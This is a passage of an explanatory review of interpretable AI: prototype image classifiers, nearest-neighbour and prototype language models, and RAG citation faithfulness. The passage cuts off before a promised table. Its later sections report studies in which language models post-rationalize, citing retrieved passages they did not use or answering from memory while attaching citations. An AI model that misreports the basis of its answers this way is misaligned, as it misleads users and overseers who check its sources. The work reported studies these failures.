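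They then ran the search on 200 correctly classified images, trying to move each of the five best-matching prototypes. At least one moved in 99.5 percent of images with ResNet-18 and in 93.0 percent with ResNet-34. Training ResNet-18 to resist such noise reduced its rate to 34.0 percent, but its accuracy fell from 75.8 to 56.3 percent. The same training reduced ResNet-34's rate to 27.0 percent and its accuracy from 79.6 to 58.8 percent.

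Somebody has to craft that noise, so this experiment provides little evidence about ordinary photographs. In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, a change people can barely see. A hospital could easily do this by accident when its data come from different sources. The ResNet-18 version scored 80.2 percent on test images compressed in the same pattern, but only 44.8 percent on the uncompressed originals.

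The network had evidently learned to use the compression, which indicated which half of the species a bird belonged to. Yet its explanations showed plausible matches between bird parts and gave no sign of compression. Compressing training images of all species at random nearly closed the gap, with 74.7 percent on the compressed pattern and 76.3 percent on the originals. But a developer has to suspect compression before trying this. Similarly, if one clinic's camera had taken most of a hospital's melanoma photographs, the dermatologist might be shown ragged borders while differences in that camera's images affected the scores.

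In the HIVE study, Kim and colleagues found that people also disagree with high similarity scores on unaltered pictures, not only on those with crafted noise or compression.

### Boxes in the wrong place

A separate problem is how ProtoPNet draws its boxes. It enlarges the 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and encloses the highest 5 percent of values. This treats each cell as if it depended only on the pixels beneath it, but every layer of a deep network combines neighboring regions, so a single cell may depend on the entire photograph. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that ProtoPNet's code computes how large an area each cell depends on but never uses the result.

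Researchers tested whether the highlighted pixels matter by deleting them, most important first, up to 2 percent of the image. If they do matter, the similarity score should drop quickly. The researchers compared the standard highlights with those from prototype relevance propagation (PRP), which traces a similarity score back through the network's layers to the pixels. They also tested ProtoTree, a related design in which prototype matches determine the path through a decision tree.

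For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, deleting the pixels in the standard highlight left 98 percent of the similarity on average, so the highlight had largely missed the pixels that the similarity depended on. Deleting the pixels that PRP selected left 77 percent. PRP was also more faithful for ProtoPNet, but the difference was small on cropped bird pictures, probably because the bird fills the picture and most highlights will land on it.

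These errors can make a sound model look biased. In the standard highlights, 35.4 percent of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9 percent of the matched patches in test images appeared to show background instead of a bird. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5 percent. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier work with the opposite error, in which ProtoPNet's imprecise highlights hid its reliance on an irrelevant mark in the images.

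Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, ran the complementary test. They left the pixels inside the box unchanged and searched for changes outside it that would lower the similarity of the best-matching prototype. If the box showed everything that mattered, no such change would lower it. They then retrained the networks with two fixes. One hides random rectangles of the training images. The other processes each image a second time with everything outside the highlighted area masked, and penalizes any difference in the similarities. The table gives the results on bird pictures for the best version of each network, in percent. TesNet and ProtoPool are variants of ProtoPNet.

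| Network | Loss of similarity, original | Loss of similarity, repaired | Accuracy on altered images, original | Accuracy on altered images, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 1.7 | 68.2 | 74.0 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 0.1 | 75.8 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 8.4 | 76.0 | 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 1.7 | 70.4 | 78.0 |

The search was for the most damaging changes, so ordinary variation in the background would do less harm. But a loss of 23.7 percent can still matter in a close case. If the ragged border in the mole table lost that much, melanoma's lead would shrink from 1.02 points to 0.09, even though the border itself had not changed.

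The repairs did not lower accuracy on unaltered pictures for any of the four networks. The masking penalty added about 40 percent to training time, while hiding random rectangles added almost none. For ProtoPNet, the rectangles alone cut the loss of similarity to 5.0 percent. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, instead change the architecture to limit the area that each cell depends on.

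### Training prototypes to look alike

Better boxes show where a match occurred, but they do not close the semantic gap. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, attribute that gap to how ProtoPNet uses class labels. In their imagined cartoons, children are happy whenever the picture contains the sun or a dog. Because ProtoPNet's training pulls images of the same class toward the same prototypes, it could learn one prototype for both the sun and the dog, and would then classify the cartoons well while giving explanations that match a dog with the sun.

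PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it learns the classes. Training makes two altered versions of each picture, choosing alterations that leave it looking much the same to people. The network distributes each patch over the available prototypes, with shares that add up to 1. If z′ and z″ are the shares for the same patch in the two versions, training minimizes

−log(z′ · z″), averaged over all patches

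This term is zero only when both versions assign the whole patch to the same prototype. The network could achieve that by using a single prototype for everything, so another term requires every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of images. Training uses class labels only afterward, to fit the class weights and fine-tune the prototypes.

The class weights in PIP-Net are never negative, and most are zero, which shortens the explanations. An image that matches no relevant prototype gets low scores for every class, so the software can decline to label it, as the dermatologist would want if the photograph showed something other than skin.

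But PIP-Net gives up part of what projection provided. Its prototypes are outputs of the network, and the patches it displays are training examples that strongly activate them. These patches illustrate the prototypes, but the model doesn't compare them with the input. Human judgment also enters training only through the choice of image alterations. If these change a picture's color, the network learns to ignore color, whether or not color matters for the diagnosis. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes with no clear concept behind them, and it adapts the prototypes to individual users.

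ProtoViT, the model in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024), keeps projection but builds each prototype from several small pieces instead of a rectangular patch. A rectangular patch may contain an eye, a beak and some sky, and a person cannot tell which of them affected the classification. For each piece, ProtoViT finds the most similar patch in the new image, without using any patch twice, and it requires the matched patches to lie close together. Training can drop pieces that do not fit with the others.

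Ma and colleagues report that their network is generally more accurate than earlier prototype networks. They criticize ProtoPFormer, another design for vision transformers, because its designers skipped projection after finding that it reduced accuracy. They argue that without projection, the nearest training patch may be arbitrarily far from the prototype, so showing that patch explains nothing.

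ProtoViT's outlines are sharper, but pixels outside them can still affect the score. In a vision transformer, every patch embedding can draw on the whole image. ProtoViT also subtracts a summary of the whole image from each patch embedding before comparing it with the prototypes. A test like that of Sacha and colleagues would be needed to measure how much the outside pixels affect the score.

Other designs address narrower faults. LucidPPN separates color from shape and texture, so the dermatologist can see whether color contributed to a match. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses image segmentation, which divides a picture into objects, to guide what the prototypes cover. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) addresses prototypes that all converge on the single most useful region, such as ten versions of the same bird's head, which look like ten pieces of evidence but amount to little more than one.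 Earlier designs added penalties to training to keep prototypes apart, while the 2026 design builds the separation into the geometry of the embedding.

### Removing a bad prototype

Developers can also remove a specific prototype from a prototype network. Unlike a deleted neighbor in kNN, the removed prototype is not replaced by another, so it no longer adds points to any decision.

Researchers have used PIP-Net this way on medical images. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) describes a PIP-Net trained to tell benign from malignant skin lesions. Some of its prototypes showed features of the lesions, but one showed colored patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. An ordinary classifier could have used the same shortcut without anyone noticing. PIP-Net displayed it in its list of prototypes, and developers can disable such a prototype by hand.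 On X-rays of fractures, PIP-Net learned prototypes that correspond to recognized fracture types. The lists can be long, though. In *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a study of chest X-rays, the PIP-Net used for comparison had 768 prototypes.

Disabling a prototype does not stop the network from relearning the same shortcut the next time it is trained. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduces ProtoPDebug to address this. The software shows a person each prototype along with images that match it strongly, and the person clicks on matches that rest on something irrelevant, such as a colored patch. ProtoPDebug cuts out that part and retrains the network with a penalty for prototypes that respond to it. One click can replace pixel-by-pixel corrections on several images. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) aims to make editing faster. It uses a Rashomon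 set, a collection of models that perform about equally well, to let users edit a prototype network in real time.

In ProtoPDebug's network, an irrelevant feature can affect the output only through a prototype, but a person may still not recognize which prototype is responsible. In the compression experiment, the prototypes showed birds, so a reviewer would have had little reason to suspect compression. With ProtoTree's standard highlights, a careful reviewer might have rejected a third of the prototypes for showing background, even though almost none of them depended on it. Debugging by hand therefore works best for shortcuts that are visible and confined to one place, like a colored patch, and it needs accurate highlights.

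Elhadri and colleagues warn that human corrections can reduce a model's accuracy when useful features do not match human intuition, and that a malicious reviewer could corrupt the model. *Birds look like cars* (2025) examines prototype networks from an attacker's point of view.

### How far the designs have come

Elhadri and colleagues also wrote the most recent broad review of these networks. They began with 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and selected 53 from leading venues, published between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 42 deal with images and only two with text. The number of papers per year rose until 2023 and then fell. They suggest that unsolved problems may have slowed the field, though they note that gaps in their search could also explain the decline.

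They conclude that prototype networks have not become a competitive alternative to post hoc explanation, mainly because of the number and quality of the prototypes. Training is harder to tune than for ordinary networks, and repeated runs on the same data can produce different prototypes, so an auditor would have to inspect the prototypes again after every retraining. Medical images add difficulties. Many prototype networks are built on image networks trained at 224 by 224 pixels, while a mammogram has millions of pixels. In medical studies, many of the learned prototypes are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

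The reviewers also find no agreement on how to judge explanations. Automated measures such as the test by Sacha and colleagues are easy to run, but each detects only one fault. Evaluation by domain experts on real tasks would be better, but it is expensive and rare. They found many proposed remedies for poor prototypes, but none of the 53 papers addressed the problems the review lists under safety and practical use.

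Some recent work avoids training the image network and the prototypes together. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), which analyzes images of the digestive tract, keeps a pretrained network fixed and builds an interpretable classifier on its embeddings. It argues that joint training makes it impossible to tell whether good results come from the prototypes or from changes to the underlying network. It also describes a method that breaks the last step of an already trained classifier into prototypes while preserving its accuracy. A hospital could then keep a model it had already validated, but the prototypes would still use that model's embedding, including any sensitivity to cameras or image compression.

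## Can a language model be built so that its predictions point to examples?

Most prototype networks classify images, for example by choosing a diagnosis from a short list, which is much simpler than writing a report. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has 50,000 or more. For its predictions to point to examples, the model would have to link each prediction to particular passages of text.

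### Looking up what came next

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, gave a language model a case base. Their software runs a trained model over a collection of documents once. For every token, it stores the model's embedding of the preceding text, together with the token that followed. When the model later predicts a token, the software computes the embedding of the text so far, finds the k closest stored contexts and checks what came next in each. The combined system is called kNN-LM. It gives each token y a neighbor probability and mixes that with the model's own:

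p_kNN(y) = Σ exp(−dᵢ) over the neighbors followed by y, divided by Σ exp(−dᵢ) over all neighbors

p(y) = λ · p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) · p_model(y)

Here dᵢ is the squared distance to neighbor i, and λ sets the weight of the neighbors. Suppose the dermatologist's software is drafting a report and has reached "The biopsy confirmed a malignant". With four neighbors and invented distances, the vote looks like this:

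| Next word in the stored passage | Squared distance | exp(−distance) |
|---|---|---|
| melanoma | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| tumor | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| melanoma | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| lesion | 2.0 | 0.14 |

The neighbors give "melanoma" 58 percent and "tumor" 29 percent. Suppose the model alone gives them 20 and 50 percent. With λ = 0.25, the mixture gives "melanoma" 29 percent and "tumor" 45 percent, so "tumor" is still more likely. With λ = 0.65, "melanoma" is more likely, at 44 percent to 37 percent for "tumor". Khandelwal and colleagues found that λ = 0.25 worked best on Wikipedia text like that in the model's training data, and λ = 0.65 on text from an unfamiliar domain.

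An overseer can therefore calculate how much of a word's probability came from stored passages. At λ = 0.25, the neighbors supply about half of the probability of "melanoma" and a sixth of the probability of "tumor". The rest comes from the network and doesn't point to any example. At that setting, editing the case base can change a word's probability by at most 25 percentage points. Reading the neighbors is also harder than in the example, because the software used 1,024 for every token.

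Researchers usually judge such models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the text that actually follows. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, adding a case base of 103 million entries lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Every entry came from text the model had already been trained on.

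Changing the case base could also replace some training. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia reached a perplexity of 13.73 with a case base of about 3 billion tokens, which was better than the 15.17 reached by a model trained on all 3 billion. A case base of books cut a Wikipedia model's perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47, though a model trained on books reached 11.89. These results suggested that a hospital could update a model's knowledge by replacing documents in the case base.

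### Lower perplexity without better writing or reasoning

Later tests showed that the gain in perplexity did not make the generated text better. In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) asked three English teachers and editors to compare continuations from GPT-2 with and without neighbors. The neighbors had lowered perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, but the evaluators preferred plain GPT-2 in 51 percent of comparisons and kNN-LM in 49 percent.

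Part of the explanation is that a few large gains can lower the average error even when most predictions get slightly worse. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) points out that mixing helps only where the neighbors give the correct token a higher probability than the model does. Wang and colleagues found that this held for just 42 percent of tokens. As the generated text grew longer, the neighbors' predictions also lost certainty faster than the model's own, probably because the search used text the model had written.

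Geng, Zhao and Rush repeated the test in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) with three newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Neighbors gave small gains on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, but usually hurt reasoning. On grade-school mathematics problems, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 14.83 percent to 12.05 percent with a general case base and to 13.48 percent with one made from mathematics textbooks.

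Poor retrieval was only part of the problem. When the researchers put the test questions and their answers into the case base, accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 23.64 to 46.40 percent. The system still got more than half of the questions wrong, even though the correct answer was among its neighbors.

Some of these errors are easy to understand from the neighbors. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model on its own correctly answered Tesco, while kNN-LM answered Asda. One retrieved passage had the words "Supermarket giant" just before "Asda". The phrase resembles the question but doesn't show that Asda is the largest. Someone who saw that passage would know why the answer was wrong and might distrust it. In another case, kNN-LM correctly labeled a review as positive because of upbeat sentences in mathematics textbooks, which gave no reason to believe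 the label.

### Keeping the benefit and discarding the passages

More recent work drops the examples but keeps some of the benefit of neighbors. A case base for a 7-billion-parameter model stores 4,096 numbers for every token, so 5 billion tokens take up about 40 terabytes. In *MLP Memory*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the neighbor probabilities directly from the embedding. It takes up 4 gigabytes and produces its first token 5.6 times as fast as kNN-LM.

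On five question-answering tests with Mistral 7B, the imitation also raised average accuracy more, from 32.12 to 36.06 percent, while kNN-LM raised it only to 32.57. *Memory Decoder* (2025) uses the same idea, and its small memory network lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 Large from 15.80 to about 12. But neither memory can provide a passage for an overseer to check, and deleting a document no longer changes the output.

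Researchers still use kNN-LM for narrower purposes. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses kNN-LM's case base to estimate how much each piece of the context contributed to a generated token. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) uses kNN-LM to test whether stored examples improve a model's grammar with rare words, and *kNNProxy* (2026) adapts it to detect machine-written text. *kNNProxy* also cites later evidence that the gains from neighbors fall mainly on common tokens, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues had thought that neighbors helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts.

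### Prototypes for the next word

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a design that puts the reference points inside the model instead of in a separate case base. Ley began the work as an intern at Guide Labs, which sells interpretable language models, and two of the other three authors work there.

Copying ProtoPNet directly would have required too many weights, because it gives every prototype a separate weight for every class. With 16,384 prototypes and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that would be over 800 million weights, more than half the size of the largest model in the study. PRISM instead uses the output layer that every language model already has. This layer, W, converts the network's final embedding z into a raw score for each token, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability.

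Each PRISM prototype pᵢ is a learned point in the same space as z. The software compares z with every prototype by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It keeps the k most similar prototypes and sets any negative similarity to zero. The remaining similarities are the activations aᵢ, and they split the embedding and the logits into parts:

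z = Σ aᵢ pᵢ + r

logits = Σ aᵢ (W pᵢ) + W r

The residual r is what the active prototypes don't capture. Each prototype has a fixed list of token scores, W pᵢ, which its activation scales. Activations are never negative, but a prototype can still lower a token's total score, because its own score for that token may be negative.

In one example, a PRISM model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, has to predict the word after "with a little" in a sentence about fixing broken things. Sixteen prototypes are active. One responds to set phrases and favors "bit", another favors practical words such as "help" and "work", and a third favors "love", "care" and "effort". Anyone with the list of active prototypes can see which ones raised or lowered each candidate word, and can read training passages near each prototype.

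The parts always add up exactly to the logits because the residual is defined as the remainder. This would be true even if the prototypes were random points, so the explanation's value depends on how much of the prediction goes through the prototypes and whether they correspond to recognizable groups of examples.

Ley and colleagues tested the TinyStories model with the prototypes and the residual removed in turn. Its perplexity was about 3.5 with both parts, 6.6 without the residual, and more than 11,000 without the prototypes. The prototypes therefore contribute far more to the predictions, but the residual can still decide a close case. If the prototypes favored "benign" over "malignant" by 0.2 points and the residual favored "malignant" by 0.5, the model would write "malignant" in the report even though the explanation on the screen supported "benign". An overseer therefore needs to see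 the residual's contribution as well.

### What ties the prototypes to training text

Training encourages the connection to examples with two clustering terms. It minimizes

prediction error + λ₀ · |r|² − λ₁ · R₁ − λ₂ · R₂

R₁ takes each prototype's highest activation on any token in the current batch of text and averages this over the prototypes. Raising R₁ pulls every prototype toward some real token in its context. R₂ takes each token's highest activation by any prototype and averages this over the tokens, so raising it pulls every token toward some prototype. ProtoPNet's clustering term works similarly, but it also uses class labels, which ordinary text does not have.

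These terms brought the prototypes much closer to real tokens and barely worsened prediction. In the TinyStories model, the average prototype's similarity to its closest real token was 0.179 without them and 0.987 with them, while perplexity rose only from 3.47 to 3.49. In a story about a birthday cake, the prototype that contributed most favored "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" before clustering and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" afterward.

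A developer might prefer to add prototypes to a model that already exists. Ley and colleagues tried this by keeping a finished TinyStories network fixed and training prototypes and a new output layer on top, in some versions with a small adapter between them. Perplexity stayed about the same, but the prototypes were poorly grounded:

| | Prototypes added to a finished model (best values) | PRISM trained from the start |
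|---|---|---|
| Prototype's similarity to its closest token | 0.473 | 0.987 |
| Token's similarity to its closest prototype | 0.317 | 0.869 |
| Share of the correct token's support that comes from prototypes | 72 percent | 94 percent |

The two similarities in the middle column come from different versions, so no single version did that well on both. Retraining the whole network might have worked better, but the researchers did not try it. For now, a company that wants well-grounded prototypes has to train a new model.

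### The price in accuracy and computing

To measure the cost, Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and ordinary models of the same size on the same data. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages. The other collection is a version of Nemotron-CC, a large set of web text, with added code and scientific data. The table shows average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests, in percent:

| Training data | Model size | Training tokens | Ordinary model | PRISM |
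|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 10 billion | 44.23 | 42.91 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 10 billion | 46.20 | 44.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 10 billion | 47.35 | 45.22 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 10 billion | 48.89 | 48.95 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 10 billion | 49.67 | 47.32 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 50 billion | not trained | 49.75 |

PRISM's best result is the tie at 1.6 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, but it does not show that the performance gap disappears with size, because that model came from a later run with better settings. It used 16,384 prototypes with 32 active at a time, while the smaller models used 8,192 with 256 active. PRISM's perplexity was also still worse than that of the model it tied with, at 15.96 compared with 15.24.

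On Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed five times as much training data to match the ordinary model's score. Its average fell to 46.74 at 20 billion tokens before rising again. An ordinary model would probably also have improved with 50 billion tokens, so the last row shows that PRISM can reach the earlier score, but not that it can match an ordinary model trained on the same amount of data. These are small models by 2026 standards, and the results don't show how much prototypes would reduce a much larger model's performance.

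The prototypes add little to the computation needed to train on a given amount of data. At the largest size, they make up 1.7 percent of the parameters. Training ran at 40,400 tokens per second on one processor, 97.3 percent of the ordinary model's speed, and memory use rose from 49.1 to 50.9 gigabytes. PRISM may also need more data to reach the ordinary model's accuracy, which would add more computation than the prototypes do.

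### Faster attribution, checked against another estimate

PRISM can also speed up training data attribution. Influence functions have to account for how a model's parameters interact, which is very expensive with billions of them. Ley and colleagues restrict the calculation to the prototypes. For a training token s and a prediction q, the score is

score(s, q) = Σ uᵢ(q) · gᵢ(s), summed over the prototypes active for s

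gᵢ(s) describes how s pushes on prototype i in training, and uᵢ(q) describes how moving that prototype would affect the prediction. The calculation of uᵢ(q) also has to allow for prototypes that are often active together, since moving one changes the effect of moving another. Clustering reduces this overlap, so the software can treat the prototypes as nearly independent. In one TinyStories model, the most connected 5 percent of prototypes accounted for 94.6 percent of the overlap without clustering and 65.1 percent with strong clustering.

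Only a few prototypes are active for each training token, so the software can store a short record of them in advance. A query on a 124-million-parameter model ran 470 times as fast with these records as EK-FAC, a standard approximation of influence functions for large networks, but only about twice as fast without them. The test covered five pieces of text and did not include the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

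The shortcut loses some accuracy even when compared with PRISM's full prototype calculation. A fast version kept about 80 percent of the training sequences that the full calculation placed in its top 5 percent. The rankings also overlapped substantially with those from EK-FAC, but this shows only that two estimates agree. Ley and colleagues do not treat EK-FAC as ground truth, and they leave retraining tests to future work. Their calculation also holds the rest of the network fixed, so it leaves out any effect a training passage had on the layers that determine which prototypes become active.

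### Correcting a model through its prototypes

An engineer can change PRISM's behavior without retraining by scaling a prototype's contribution up or down. Ley and colleagues fitted such corrections for four multiple-choice tests and raised average accuracy by 2.72 points. The same procedure raised it by 0.32 points when it used features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same model, though these features did slightly better than the prototypes on one test.

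The model had answered "white light" to a question about how an incandescent bulb differs from an LED. The correction weakened a prototype for colors and strengthened two for electricity and heat, which changed the answer to "heat", the correct choice. The study presents this correction alongside passages about bulbs wasting energy as heat. Those passages show what the prototypes respond to, but the model did not use them when it answered.

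The researchers also tried to reduce sexual content. They searched the prototypes' favored tokens for keywords, flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes and suppressed them while the model generated text. Another language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for sexual content and writing quality. The average sexual content score fell from 0.668 to 0.154, and the quality score stayed at about 1, meaning understandable but awkward.

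However, the keyword search also flagged prototypes for general language about gender. One favored words such as "woman", "girl" and "transgender". Suppressing it could make the model avoid harmless subjects, which the two scores would not reveal. An overseer who reads the list of prototypes can see this mistake and take that prototype off the list.

### The network below the prototypes

PRISM's prototypes are cluster centers that don't correspond to any single training example. Ley and colleagues left out ProtoPNet's projection step because a prototype has to support many next tokens and a passage has only one. The closest real tokens are very similar to the prototypes (0.94 to 1.00 in most of the larger models), so their passages are fair illustrations. But being near a prototype does not show that a passage caused it to form or that the model would behave differently without that passage.

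The prototypes also act only at the last layer, after most of the network's computation. One prototype responds to text such as "The Riverwalk in San", and the tokens it favors include "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio". Its scores for these tokens have the same proportions whichever city the text is about, so other prototypes or the residual must lead the model to the right one. The earlier layers determine how strong those are. An overseer can see that the model was completing a place name, but not how it chose the place. Ley and colleagues suggest placing prototypes in earlier layers too, but have not yet tried it.

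The amount of material is another obstacle. With 32 active prototypes per token, a paragraph of 200 tokens has 6,400 prototype contributions, each with its own training passages. Ley and colleagues used a language model to give the prototypes short names, which makes the list easier to search but adds labels that could be wrong. They have not yet worked out how to combine the attributions for single tokens into an account of a whole sentence or document.

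### Steerling: concepts in the prediction, passages afterward

Guide Labs has built a larger model on a related principle. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion language model, which means that it learns by filling in masked tokens and can generate several at once. Between the network and the output layer, a concept module rebuilds the embedding from three parts:

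embedding = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The output layer then turns each part into its own contribution to every logit, as in PRISM. The 33,732 named concepts come from a library that language models compiled from sample documents, and a separate network labeled the training text with them. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well each name fitted the words associated with its concept. On average, they gave the library's names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. The unnamed concepts, which are far more numerous, capture what the library misses.

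Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. That comparison mixes the effect of the concept module with the effects of less training and a different type of model. To separate these effects better, the company compared smaller models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing. The module reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The module makes up 4 percent of the 8-billion-parameter model. Ley and colleagues report that Guide Labs also used a similar kind of suppression at this size to cut harmful outputs on a safety test from 80 to 29 percent.

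Steerling also offers what Guide Labs calls training data attribution, but this is a search for similar text. The company divided the training data into about 11 billion passages and stored an embedding of each in an 808-gigabyte index. Given a piece of generated text, the software returns the passages with the closest embeddings. These embeddings come from the network that labeled the concepts, not from Steerling, so the ranking does not reflect which passages Steerling represents similarly.

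When Madsen and colleagues searched the index for 1,000 passages that were already in it, the right passage appeared among the first ten results 96.8 percent of the time. This shows that the search works, but it does not test whether the passages influenced what the model wrote. The concepts enter Steerling's predictions directly, while the passages are a post hoc explanation, like the photographs in a twin system.

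## Does a language model that cites retrieved documents decide by them?

Steerling looks for passages after it has written its text. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the search comes first, so the passages can affect the answer. Suppose the dermatologist asks a hospital's assistant how much skin to remove around a melanoma 0.8 millimeters thick. A typical system takes five steps:

1. In advance, software splits the hospital's guidelines and reports into passages of perhaps 100 tokens and stores an embedding of each.
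2. When the question arrives, the software computes its embedding and fetches the closest passages, often five. Some systems match keywords instead, or combine the two methods.
3. The software puts the numbered passages and the question into the model's prompt, with an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them.
4. The language model writes the answer, "1 centimeter on every side".
5. The model adds the number of a passage, such as "[2]".

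Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches for passages much as a kNN classifier searches for neighbors, but no fixed rule connects the passages to the answer. A network takes the passages as input and generates the citations in the same way as the rest of its text. kNN-LM, by contrast, uses a known formula to mix its neighbors' votes into each token's probability.

The link between source and answer can therefore break in two ways. The model may misread a passage, for instance by applying a rule for thick melanomas to a thin one, or it may answer from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that seems to fit. A reader can catch the first error by opening the cited passage, but can't detect the second this way if the passage happens to agree with the answer.

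### Correct citations and faithful ones

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also helped cause the model to make the claim. If a model answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a passage that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

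A dermatologist who only wants to know whether a claim is true needs only a citation that supports it. Whether the model based its answer on the cited document matters more to the people who maintain the system, because replacing an outdated guideline may not change answers that came from training.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for RAG, for post-rationalization on real user questions. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, usually two to four tokens, added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the question again. The words "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated passage support nothing, so a model that cites that passage has probably just matched words. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 57 percent of the time when it had earlier marked that passage as relevant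 but not cited it, 55 percent when it had cited the passage for something else, and 12 percent when the passage was random.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control with nothing pasted in. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

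Citations moved this way for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. These rates are much lower than 57 percent, partly because Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, including those the model worded differently the second time. They also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and the study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

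Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a weakness in the test. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it is arguably following the instruction to cite a passage containing the answer. The test also doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken it from the article about Ledger and then chosen the citation by matching words.

Many citations fail the simpler test of correctness. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) checked research reports that 14 models had written from web searches. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. Letting models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, reduced the share of supported claims from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from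 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

That check was strict. A language model judged the claims and failed any it was unsure about, and a citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports higher citation accuracy on another benchmark, from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. A vendor's figure for citation accuracy therefore means little without the rule used to judge the citations.

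### When the passage contradicts the training

Researchers can test whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or from training by changing facts in the passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) picked a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model has used the passages if it gives the false number, and has answered from training if it repeats the original.

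Among the answers this test could classify, the share that came from training rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 1.2 percent at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3 percent at 14 billion. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 15.7 percent. In the four larger models, between 89 and 100 percent of the answers that came from training included a citation, even though no passage in the prompt still contained the year.

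The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from training more often when the edited date was less believable. It did so 4.6 percent of the time when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3 percent of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Some of these answers might therefore have followed the passage if its date had been plausible. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model's answer included both the false year and the year it had learned, with a warning that the source looked wrong. An overseer would probably prefer such an answer to either year alone.

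Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers that came from training by using entailment models, which judge whether one text supports another. These did no better than guessing. They attribute this to the model citing passages that agree with the answers it gives from memory. That would defeat any such check on ordinary passages, but the cited passages in this experiment contradicted the answers, so it seems more likely that the entailment models missed a wrong year.

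Newer models mostly defer to the text in front of them. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, showed five models a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and asked about it. The table shows how often they adopted the false answer, in percent:

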